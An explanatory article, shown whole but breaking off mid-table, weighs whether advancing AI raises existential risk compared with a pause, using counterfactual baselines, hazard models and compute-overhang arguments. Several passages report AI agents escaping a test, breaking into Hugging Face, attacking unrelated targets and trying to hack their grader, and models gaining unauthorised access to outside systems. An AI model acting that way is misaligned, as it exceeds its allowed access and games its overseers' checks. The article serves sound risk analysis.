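# Does advancing AI raise existential risk compared with a pause? How the counterfactual arguments work

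## Three baselines for judging AI research

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible loss of control to AI systems. Many researchers and companies that take this risk seriously still advance AI. They usually defend this by arguing that a pause might be safer but won't happen, and that if they stopped, others would build the same systems with less care. Whether this defence works depends on which alternative a project should be compared with, and there are at least three candidates.

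Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name four risks from AI: failure to control powerful systems, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. Loss of control would mean that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and are too capable for anyone to correct or switch off. A mild precedent occurred in July 2026 when, according to Business Standard, AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps to reach a goal) escaped a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Misuse can happen even when an AI system does what its user asks. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers got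 a model meant for designing medicines to generate new biochemical weapons.

People who agree on the list still disagree widely on the odds. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see a high likelihood of catastrophe if development continues on its current course. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

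### Capability, safety and prediction

Capability research lets AI systems do more, or do the same things at lower cost, through bigger training runs, better algorithms or better data. Safety research tries to get systems to behave as intended, detect when they don't, and limit the damage. The two overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both easier to control and easier to sell. Safety researchers also want strong models to experiment on. In a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, this was a recurring argument against pausing too early. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed that debate.

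Much capability research advances predictive capability, a system's skill at forecasting data it has not seen. Language models first develop this skill in pretraining, when they learn to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and slowest stage of building a model. Developers measure prediction by loss, the average of −log₂ p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss on the token is 1 bit, and if it was one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. Lower loss means better prediction, and other abilities tend to improve with it, because predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program takes much of the skill needed to write one.

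Pretraining produces a predictive model, trained to predict data rather than to pursue goals in the world. Developers then train it further, often into an agent. A researcher who improves prediction therefore contributes to whatever developers later build on it, including agents, and may have no say in what they build.

### What a pause would stop

A pause halts the training or improvement of AI systems above some capability level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing, or slowdown, lets the most capable ("frontier") systems keep improving, but more slowly than developers could manage. Press reports often confuse the two. When Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks in November 2026, UA.News called the delay a pause in its headline, but it was pacing, because smaller-scale research continued inside the company.

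In a mutual pause, all the leading rivals stop, usually under verification, while in a unilateral pause one lab or country stops and its rivals continue. Pauses also differ in what starts and ends them. Astral Codex Ten sorted the proposals of 2023 into a simple pause of about six months; a "surgical" pause, which would begin just before systems become dangerous and last as long as the leader's head start allows; a regulatory pause, which would last until governments had an agency able to vet new systems; and a total stop. David Manheim, who took part in the debate, later concluded that many opponents had been arguing against something supporters weren't proposing.

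*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, is the best-known request for a pause and has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. The request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

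The signatories asked for a mutual pause. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute argued that the labs would probably like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Critics thought it was too short to achieve much. Astral Codex Ten reported that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. The objections were that companies would spend longer than that preparing their next big model anyway, that chips would keep improving in the meantime, and that the companies that cared most about safety would be the most likely to comply. The institute conceded that the policies it wanted would take more than six months, and the labs did not pause.

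By December 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for slower development, though not for a halt. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies had also asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Pause advocates such as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project want more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he proposes stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, negotiating with China, and resuming only if the talks fail, as slowly as the rivalry allows. Senior Chinese AI figures rejected a slowdown in December 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026).

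### Three alternatives to a project

A counterfactual is what would have happened if a given choice had been different. Anyone who says a project raises or lowers risk is using some counterfactual as the baseline for comparison.

The baseline closest to ordinary cost-benefit thinking is the expected course of events if the paper were not written or the model not trained, and everyone else carried on. If another team would have published the same result two months later, the project's effect is two months of acceleration, plus any difference made by this team doing the work instead of the other.

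A mutual pause is a much more demanding baseline. The alternative is a world in which no leading lab does such work for a time, so the whole danger of going forward counts against the project, even if rivals were about to do the same thing.

In a unilateral pause, the chooser stops and everyone else continues. For one researcher who drops one project, this is nearly the same as the expected course. For a lab the two differ, because the expected course removes only a piece of work, while a unilateral pause removes a competitor, along with its influence on rivals and the pressure it puts on them to hurry. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in his own name, lists consequences in both directions in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). A lab that drops out of the race does not remove the danger from the remaining racers, but it can devote more of its resources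 to safety research that everyone can use, and it slightly eases the pressure to race. A lab with a comfortable lead can even stop for a while without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Fudan University, in an account of one proposal for a verified international pause, takes the more common view that a single lab's halt would accomplish much less than a collective one.

Carlsmith's essay uses a small model to show how much the choice of baseline matters. Two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if your rival does (because you trust your own safety work more), and 10% if neither rushes. He made up these figures to show the logic, and they are not estimates.

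Suppose your country tries to build the system, and the risk is 50%. Without this project, the rival would get there first and the risk would be 60%, so the project lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. If both countries had held back, the risk would have been 10%, so compared with that outcome the project raises it by 40 points. A defender who cites the first comparison and a critic who cites the second don't disagree about the facts. The defender is asking what your country should do if the rival's behaviour is fixed, while the critic is asking what the two countries should do together.

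With only two players, removing the project has the same effect as removing the player, so the 60% risk applies to both the expected course and the unilateral pause. In real cases the two baselines can differ. If the country that stopped shared its safety research, or if its withdrawal let the rival take more time, the rival's 60% would fall, and below 50% stopping alone would be the safer choice. The model also counts only extinction. Carlsmith's countries each prefer a world order that they lead, and a reader who considers permanent authoritarian rule an existential catastrophe in its own right would have to add that risk.

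Amodei uses another comparison when he argues that AI can be less dangerous with Anthropic in the field than if nobody had founded the company. This is different from asking what would happen if a lab stopped today. Any rivals that the lab spurred on would be slower if it had never existed, but they are already under way now.

### The defence in four premises

Set out in steps, the defence runs as follows.

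1. A mutual pause would be safer than continued development.
2. A mutual pause will not happen.
3. If this researcher or lab does not do the work, others will.
4. So doing the work carefully lowers the risk, compared with leaving it to others.

Premises 1 and 4 are consistent because premise 1 uses a mutual pause as its baseline and premise 4 uses the expected course. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, briefly argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company calls this a "calculated bet". It adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, which comes close to granting premise 1. Amodei does not grant it. He calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible,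 because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the benefits are large. Anyone who holds that view does not need premises 2 and 3, since they think continuing is better than even a mutual pause. The two positions often appear together, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

Premise 1 depends on how fast safety knowledge (the accumulated results that make present and later systems less dangerous) grows while capabilities stand still, and on whether unused chips and ideas pile up and cause a sudden jump afterwards. The effect of a pause may also depend on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, but that a year or two of extra time could now greatly reduce the risk.

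Evidence on premise 2 is partly political and partly technical. The US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026). In the same article, two interviewees discuss their proposal to enforce a ten-year halt by making only chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. If such schemes work, the claim that a halt could never be verified is a weaker reason for pessimism than it was. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained early on that people worried about AI tended to dismiss slowing it down before they had thought much about it.

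Carlsmith's figures allow a rough calculation of how sure one has to be of premise 2. Suppose that if you hold back, there is a chance q that your rival does too, and that if you rush, your rival won't hold back and you get there first. Holding back then carries a risk of 60 − 50q percent, against 50% for rushing, so it is safer whenever q is above 20%. Premise 2 therefore has to be stronger than the claim that a pause is unlikely. On these numbers, a 25% chance that the rival reciprocates would defeat the defence, though on other numbers the threshold could be much higher or lower.

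Premise 3 is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing. The evidence is more historical and consists of the time between one lab's result and the next lab's equivalent, how often separate teams make the same discovery, and how many teams have the money, chips and skill. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute thought very few actors could train systems beyond GPT-4. The number of actors matters less than the delay, since a replacement who arrives two years later gives the world two more years to prepare.

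Premise 4 does not follow from premises 2 and 3 alone. It also requires that the careful party is more careful than its replacement, and that its taking part does not speed up the others. Evidence for the first requirement would have to come from comparing labs' testing, safeguards and incidents, because self-assessment is a poor guide. Carlsmith notes that each competitor in a race may expect its own development to be the safer one, and they cannot all be right. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases. On the second requirement, Amodei argues that good practices spread because rivals copy whatever helps Anthropic recruit. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company which races in order to set an example also induces others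 to race.

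## How the pace of development changes total risk

The first premise of the usual defence, that a mutual pause would be safer than continued development, can be false. A slower pace gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also prolongs exposure to the imperfectly safe systems that already exist. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from and on how much researchers get done with the extra time.

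### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it adds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, keeping nuclear missiles on alert adds a little risk every month. A step risk comes from making a change, such as switching on a new system whose behaviour nobody has seen. Spreading the change over a year instead of a month does not by itself make it safer.

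Advanced AI involves both state and step hazards. The longer a model stays in wide use, the more occasions there are on which it might act against its developers' intentions, which is a state hazard. A stronger model might also show unexpected abilities during training or in its first days of use inside the lab, which is a step hazard. If nearly all the danger were state hazard, the safest course would be to move through the dangerous levels quickly, whereas if nearly all of it were step hazard, speed would matter mainly through its effect on how well people prepare. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, and that this was a big reason he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware.

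### A hazard equation for one lab

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turned Bostrom's distinction into a model of a single leading AI lab. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. The lab divides its computing power ("compute") among paying customers, capability research and safety research. The model runs from the arrival of an AI that fully automates software engineering to the arrival of one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. In any month,

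hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 at the starting milestone to 1 at the final one. The term h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a model at that level without any protection. The term k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by speed (capability gained per month) gives a monthly figure. A lab that pauses has a speed of zero, so its step hazard disappears while its state hazard remains.

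S is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan measures by the protection it gives. When S is 0, the factor e^(−S) equals 1 and the hazard applies in full. Each additional 0.69 of S halves the hazard. In the basic version of the model, the protection is permanent, so whatever researchers learn from today's AI model lowers the hazard of every later one by the same proportion.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards. If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, H is 0.12. The chance of getting through the year is 0.99^12, or about 89%, which leaves an 11% chance of catastrophe. In general, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. An H of 0.08 corresponds to about an 8% chance of catastrophe, 0.51 to 40% and 1.39 to 75%.

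A made-up example shows how slower development can be riskier. Suppose going from F = 0 to F = 1 carries a total step hazard of 0.2, state hazard is 0.01 a month throughout, and safety research achieves nothing. A lab that finishes in 10 months accumulates a hazard of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, a 26% risk. A lab that takes 20 months accumulates 0.4, a 33% risk. Both labs face the same step hazard, but the slower one is exposed to the state hazard for twice as long.

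Gan proves more generally that if safety research produces no knowledge, a lab that permanently devotes a smaller share of its compute to capability research runs more risk than a lab at full speed. In the paper's main scenario, a rule that cuts this share from 50% to 7.7% stretches development from 18 months to 30 and, if safety research is useless, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that lets labs use only older models for their research raises it by more, 16.8 points, because it adds time near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Leaving aside what happens when chips pile up during a pause, a slowdown can reduce risk only through S.

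### When a pause lowers risk

Consider a lab that stops advancing for a month, keeps doing safety research, and then resumes its old path at its old speed. Three quantities decide whether the month was worth taking. Call the monthly hazard of standing still w, the cumulative hazard still ahead A, and the monthly growth in safety knowledge m. The pause adds about w of exposure. It also shrinks everything still ahead by a fraction of about m, which saves m × A. So the pause lowers total risk when

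m × A > w

The same condition applies to longer pauses. A pause of δ months changes cumulative hazard by −[(1 − e^(−mδ))/m] × (mA − w). The term in square brackets is always positive, so the pause reduces cumulative hazard exactly when mA exceeds w. That term is smaller than δ because knowledge gained early in the pause makes the later months of waiting less dangerous, and because each month of research removes a fraction of a hazard that earlier research has already reduced.

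Gan's fitted rate for ordinary safety research, which uses 5% of the lab's compute, is m = 0.086. At that rate, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year of it multiplies later hazard by about 0.36. At the start of the scenario, the hazard ahead (A) is 1.39, and the monthly hazard during a pause (w) is only 0.00235 because the first model is not very dangerous. A 12-month pause at that point cuts the hazard ahead from 1.39 to 0.49 and adds 0.02 from exposure during the pause. The total is 0.51, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

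Other values give other answers. Suppose the system that the lab holds during the pause is more dangerous, with w = 0.02 a month at the outset. Gan's formula then gives these risks after a 12-month pause:

| Risk ahead without a pause | Safety research at Gan's fitted rate | At half that rate | At a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (A = 1.39) | 47% | 64% | 77% |
| 39% (A = 0.5) | 28% | 38% | 49% |
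| 10% (A = 0.1) | 17% | 22% | 27% |

The pause helps in the upper left of the table and hurts in the bottom row and the right-hand column. The break-even rate of learning is w divided by A, which is 0.014 a month in the top row, 0.04 in the middle row and 0.2 in the bottom row. Someone who puts the remaining risk at 10% should therefore be much harder to persuade to support a pause than someone who puts it at 75%, unless the systems already in use are nearly harmless. If w is Gan's starting value of 0.00235, research at the fitted rate would justify a pause even in the bottom row.

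Along Gan's full-speed path, A falls and w rises, so a month of pause is worth less the later it comes. At the start it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, but by month 15.9 of 18 it increases it. If the lab moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, the reduction starts at 0.255 and the pause keeps helping until month 16.7. If the lab sends all its compute to customers instead, Gan assumes that learning continues at half speed, and the pause stops reducing hazard at month 14.8. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A lab that paused at the end would still be exposed to the most dangerous system it had built, and at the final month's hazard its risk would be about 70% every month.

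This seems to contradict the advice of the group whose figures Gan borrowed. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for US regulation, recommends saving most of the slowing for late in the process, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Gan tested that idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the final milestone. The best time for a 12-month pause was still the very beginning. Assuming instead that half the early knowledge becomes obsolete as capabilities rise moved the best start only to month 2.1, with a negligible gain. Both changes together moved it to month 9.2, and the later pause then cut the risk from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate one. In this scenario, pausing immediately lowers the risk by about 45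 points, and waiting for the best time lowers it by only about 3 more.

Gan also compared whole policies under ten assumptions about how safety research works. A pause that moved compute into safety research early lowered the risk under all ten, by 21 to 68 points. The effect of restricting labs to older research models, which delays them mostly late in development, ranged from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point reduction. Late delay did well when safety research grew more productive with capability or compute, or when danger continued after the final milestone. The basic model leaves out this later danger, which would make knowledge gained at the end useful for longer.

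### Learning first, then replaying

Governments would also want to avoid falling behind a rival, so Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. The cap is about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

The "learn, then replay" policy comes closest to keeping both promises. For a year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and its capabilities don't advance. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after the year the lab has four times as much. Research speed depends on the amount of compute, not the share, so the lab can then follow the original full-speed path one year late with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The rest goes to safety research until the final milestone in month 30.

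At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under learn-then-replay, it is 2% if safety research is as productive as the fitted rate, and 8% if it is only 0.69 times as productive, the lowest productivity at which the policy still meets the ceiling. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and a company seems unlikely to volunteer for that. A milder version has 7.5 months of learning and then divides the compute more evenly. At the fitted rate, it leaves a risk of 8% and loses 4.1% of the five-year value, though still about half of the value over two years.

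If safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as the fitted rate, no policy can keep both promises. Without protection, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the fitted rate, each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip on safety research, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. At 0.57 times that rate, it would take about all 30. If research were any slower, a regulator would have to accept either more danger or more delay.

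All these percentages follow from judgments, and Gan says that they are not estimates. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. It attached the 40% to a system of capped risk assessments, but Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect and set the productivity of safety research to match. The factor of 0.36 is therefore no evidence that a year of safety work would have such an effect. The equal split between state and step hazard is also an assumption. The inequality between mA and w does not depend on these choices, and its terms are the quantities that people who disagree about a pause should be debating.

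### Technological growth as a route to safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general economic case for speed. It considers technology as a whole, including weapons and vaccines. Suppose first that the hazard in any year depends only on the technology level. Humanity then passes through each level once, and the risk it faces there is the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent at it. Faster development shortens the time at every level, so it lowers cumulative risk, even if it brings a more dangerous period forward and looks reckless to people at the time.

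In one example, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 2% a year. Skipping ten years of that hazard raises the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points from a baseline of 65%. Stopping for good is fatal, because even a tiny constant hazard eventually destroys a civilization that never escapes it. If the world could return to 1924, the yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

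The result changes for step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner model as proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If a society doubles its speed, it crosses a given stretch of technology in half the time, but its hazard at each moment is 2^ζ times as high, so the total hazard of the stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

- If ζ is 1, doubling the speed changes nothing. Each new technology carries its own risk, whenever it comes.
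- If ζ is below 1, going faster is safer.
- If ζ is above 1, going faster is more dangerous. At ζ = 1.5, doubling the speed adds about 41% to the danger of the stretch.

Gan's equation sets ζ = 1 in the step term. A higher value seems plausible for AI if hurried labs test less, or if fast progress leaves no time to notice a warning before the next model arrives, but nobody has estimated ζ for AI.

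Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that spends on safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a larger share of income on protection. The hazard can rise and then fall as technology advances, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. Once this spending begins, acceleration can lower total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. They warn that this depends on good policy, and that the effect of speed is ambiguous where developing a technology is itself the danger. They also say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

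The revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), goes a little further in favour of growth, concluding that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage on the case in which hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. In that case, faster growth makes transitions more dangerous and the safest rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. 2PM concludes from the paper that a pause merely increases exposure. That doesn't follow, because we can infer little from a rule about the best permanent growth rate about a temporary halt in one field, during which researchers work on making that field safer.

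The growth argument's simplest result assumes a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how an unbalanced acceleration can raise total risk. Suppose dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, while safety measures, which improve with time regardless of technology, divide the hazard by (1 + t)². Cumulative hazard over all time is then 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and safety measures improve no faster than before, cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A lab that improves AI capability faster than anyone improves AI safety is closer to this case than to the balanced one.

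Timescale also limits the growth argument. A reader in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a one-year pause in AI adds about 0.001 to cumulative hazard. In Gan's scenario, a single month of early pause reduces it by more than a hundred times that amount. Even if safety research were a hundred times less productive than the fitted rate, a year of it would reduce cumulative hazard by more than 0.01, ten times the background hazard the pause adds. The term w separately covers the danger of AI models already in use. So the growth argument carries weight against a halt lasting generations, but hardly any against a halt of a year or two.

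### Waiting until a launch is safe enough

Damon Binder's 2021 model of AI deployment makes the same comparison for a single event. As Bostrom (2026) summarises it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best moment to launch a superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose other dangers threaten humanity at a rate b each year until the launch, and a launch at time t fails with probability p(t). The chance of getting through both the wait and the launch is e^(−bt) × (1 − p). If safety work shrinks p at a rate r each year, one more year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by a fraction r × p/(1 − p) and lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by a fraction b. Waiting improves the overall chance as long as the first fraction is larger.

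With r at 10% and b at 0.2%, that means waiting until the launch risk falls to about 2%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the wait would take about 32 years. If safety work went five times as fast, the launch risk would have to fall to 0.4%, but the wait would be under 10 years. Faster safety work therefore shortens the best delay in this example, and a call for a long pause assumes that safety progress will be slow but not hopeless. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller model, where intermediate-to-slow progress leads to the longest waits, while very fast and very slow progress both favour an earlier launch.

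Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays than these because he counts the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average and whom a superintelligence might save from ageing and disease. If their death rate of about 2.5% a year replaces the 0.2%, the same rule allows a launch at a risk of about 20%. Bostrom's own calculations mostly give delays of less than ten years. For someone concerned only with existential risk, ordinary deaths don't count as background hazard, so the rule again gives the longer delays.

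For many of his settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, safety researchers could work on the system itself. But the plan assumes that a finished, undeployed system carries little state hazard. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test at the time, so a model carries some state hazard even before it is released.

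### What safety research can do with extra time

All these models depend on m, the rate at which safety research turns time into protection. Opponents of the 2023 pause argued that m would be close to zero during a halt, because engineers make complex systems safe by building them, watching them fail and correcting them. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would have restricted researchers to models that, in the opponents' view, already behaved fairly well, and would have taught them little about stronger ones. The opponents pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on and worked mainly on theory and toy problems, much of which proved of little use for later systems. They contrasted this with the later success of training on human ratings, which turned large language models into usable assistants and also made them safer. However, researchers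 had first developed that method in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, so some of the work on toy problems did prove useful.

This history is decent evidence that m rises with capability. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because researchers would still have the existing models to study. During a halt at GPT-4 they would have had GPT-4, whereas researchers in the 2010s had nothing comparable. The main question is how long researchers could keep learning from a given model, and the opponents' evidence doesn't settle it.

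Like the opponents, Amodei has a low opinion of a pause in 2023. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He considers current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. His best evidence is that they now misbehave in the ways safety researchers worry about. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Researchers can reproduce such behaviour, look for its causes and test remedies, which they mostly could not do with the 2023 models.

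But the same incident is evidence that w has also risen. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. So a pause in 2026 may teach more per month than one in 2023 would have, but each month also carries more risk. Gan's condition favours a pause when models are strong enough to learn from but still weak enough to live with. Amodei is in effect arguing that the world is in that interval now.

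His conclusion about 2023 is less secure. That year's models carried little state hazard, so by Gan's condition very little safety progress would have been enough to justify a pause then. Even at the start of Gan's scenario, where the first model is already far beyond GPT-4, research at a fiftieth of the fitted rate would be enough. Slow safety progress alone therefore does not show that a 2023 pause would have been useless. A critic has to argue either that almost nothing learned from those models would have carried over to later ones, or that the pause would have had other drawbacks, such as a build-up of unused chips or using up political support that would have been more valuable later.

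The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and it doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart. A pause strict enough to stop everything that might improve capabilities would also stop much of the safety research that is supposed to justify it, while a looser pause would let capabilities rise gradually. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety compute, so that a company that used it for capability research would fund that research alone but share the gains with its competitors. The safety share would begin at about 5% of compute and rise to perhaps 25% if the results were good. If companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best algorithms out of the safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant to their real systems.

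More compute for safety would probably not make up for less time. Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns, so a lab that moves all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual amount, learns only 2.7 times as fast. If that is roughly right, a few months with every chip on safety cannot replace years of ordinary work. But this is an assumption, like the rest of the scenario, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Labs could gather some evidence without a pause by recording how often a safeguard developed on one generation of models still works on the next.

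## Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause

In most of the calculations so far, a lab resumed at its old speed after a pause. A real lab would probably resume faster, because during the pause chipmakers would keep producing chips, researchers would keep having ideas, and users would keep finding out what existing models can do. An overhang is a stock of such unused resources that allows a sudden jump in capabilities once somebody uses it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says there is an overhang to the extent that leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Its size is then measured in tenfold increases in training compute.

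The argument against a pause starts from a ban of, say, five years on training above some level. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the ban. When it ends, labs can use all of those improvements at once, and capabilities advance as much in months as they otherwise would have in years. People then have less time to examine each system before the next one arrives, although the pause was meant to give them more.

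Opponents of the 2023 pause relied heavily on that last step. They expected AI to improve gradually without a pause, because each extra unit of compute adds less capability than the one before. Each new system would be only modestly stronger than its predecessor, so developers could use the older, well-tested system to help align it. After a sudden jump, the strongest tested system would be too weak to help. One opponent thought that almost all the risk from misaligned AI lay in such a rapid, discontinuous rise in capability, known as a fast takeoff. He estimated how large the jump could be from the price-performance of graphics chips, which had doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a given sum buys 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

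Those are long pauses. Over the six months that the 2023 letter requested, the same trend makes chips only about 15% better value.

It is also uncertain how much lost ground a lab would recover after a pause. It might return to the curve it would have followed without the pause, or it might resume its old rate of growth from where it stopped, without a jump. *Cruxes for overhang* puts the answer "somewhere in the middle". *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search for other technologies that jumped ahead after a halt, which found none. A reader then suggested warships. According to a follow-up there, tonnage records do suggest an overhang for the US navy between the world wars and perhaps for Italy's, but not for the other great powers. Even the American case is ambiguous, because war also contributed to the fleet's later growth.

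### Unused chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to *Data Insights*, a series by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI found roughly sixfold growth in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and some weak signs that growth has slowed further since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, a common unit of AI computing power. The world's entire stock was equivalent to a little over 15 million H100s at the start of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

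If the stock of compute grows as fast as sales, it will be 2.5 times as large after a one-year halt in training, about 6 times as large after two years and nearly 100 times as large after five. The five-year figure is probably too high, since AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But spending on chips could continue through a training pause if companies can still sell the use of existing models. Even without a pause, the leading labs have some room to scale up on existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute lies outside these labs, which have been growing partly by taking a larger share of it.

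Estimates of how much the extra chips would speed up progress rest on judgment. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project describes a US–Chinese agreement, called Plan A, that pauses software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, applies that rule to the plan's figures. By 2033 compute has grown about 100-fold, so if the deal collapsed then, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 compute has grown about 10,000-fold, and the explosion would take less than a day. Nobody knows whether the rule holds over so wide a range, because extra chips cannot shorten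 every experiment.

How much this matters depends on the risk without a pause. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the accumulated chips could create a danger that did not exist before. So the overhang objection is strongest for people who are fairly optimistic about AI without a pause.

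### When catching up lowers risk

One advantage of a faster return is that the lab spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. Gan isolates this effect by assuming that safety research achieves nothing, so a pause can help only by speeding up progress afterwards. Research speed in the scenario rises with the square root of a lab's compute. After a 12-month pause at the start, the lab has four times the compute, so it moves twice as fast as it would have from the same point without the pause. This advantage shrinks as the lab catches up with its old schedule, but at the final milestone it is still moving about 35% faster.

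Gan's formula gives the following results for pauses of different lengths at the start of the scenario:

| Length of pause | Compute on resuming | Time from resuming to the final milestone | Delay of the final milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | 0 |
| 6 months | 2× | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
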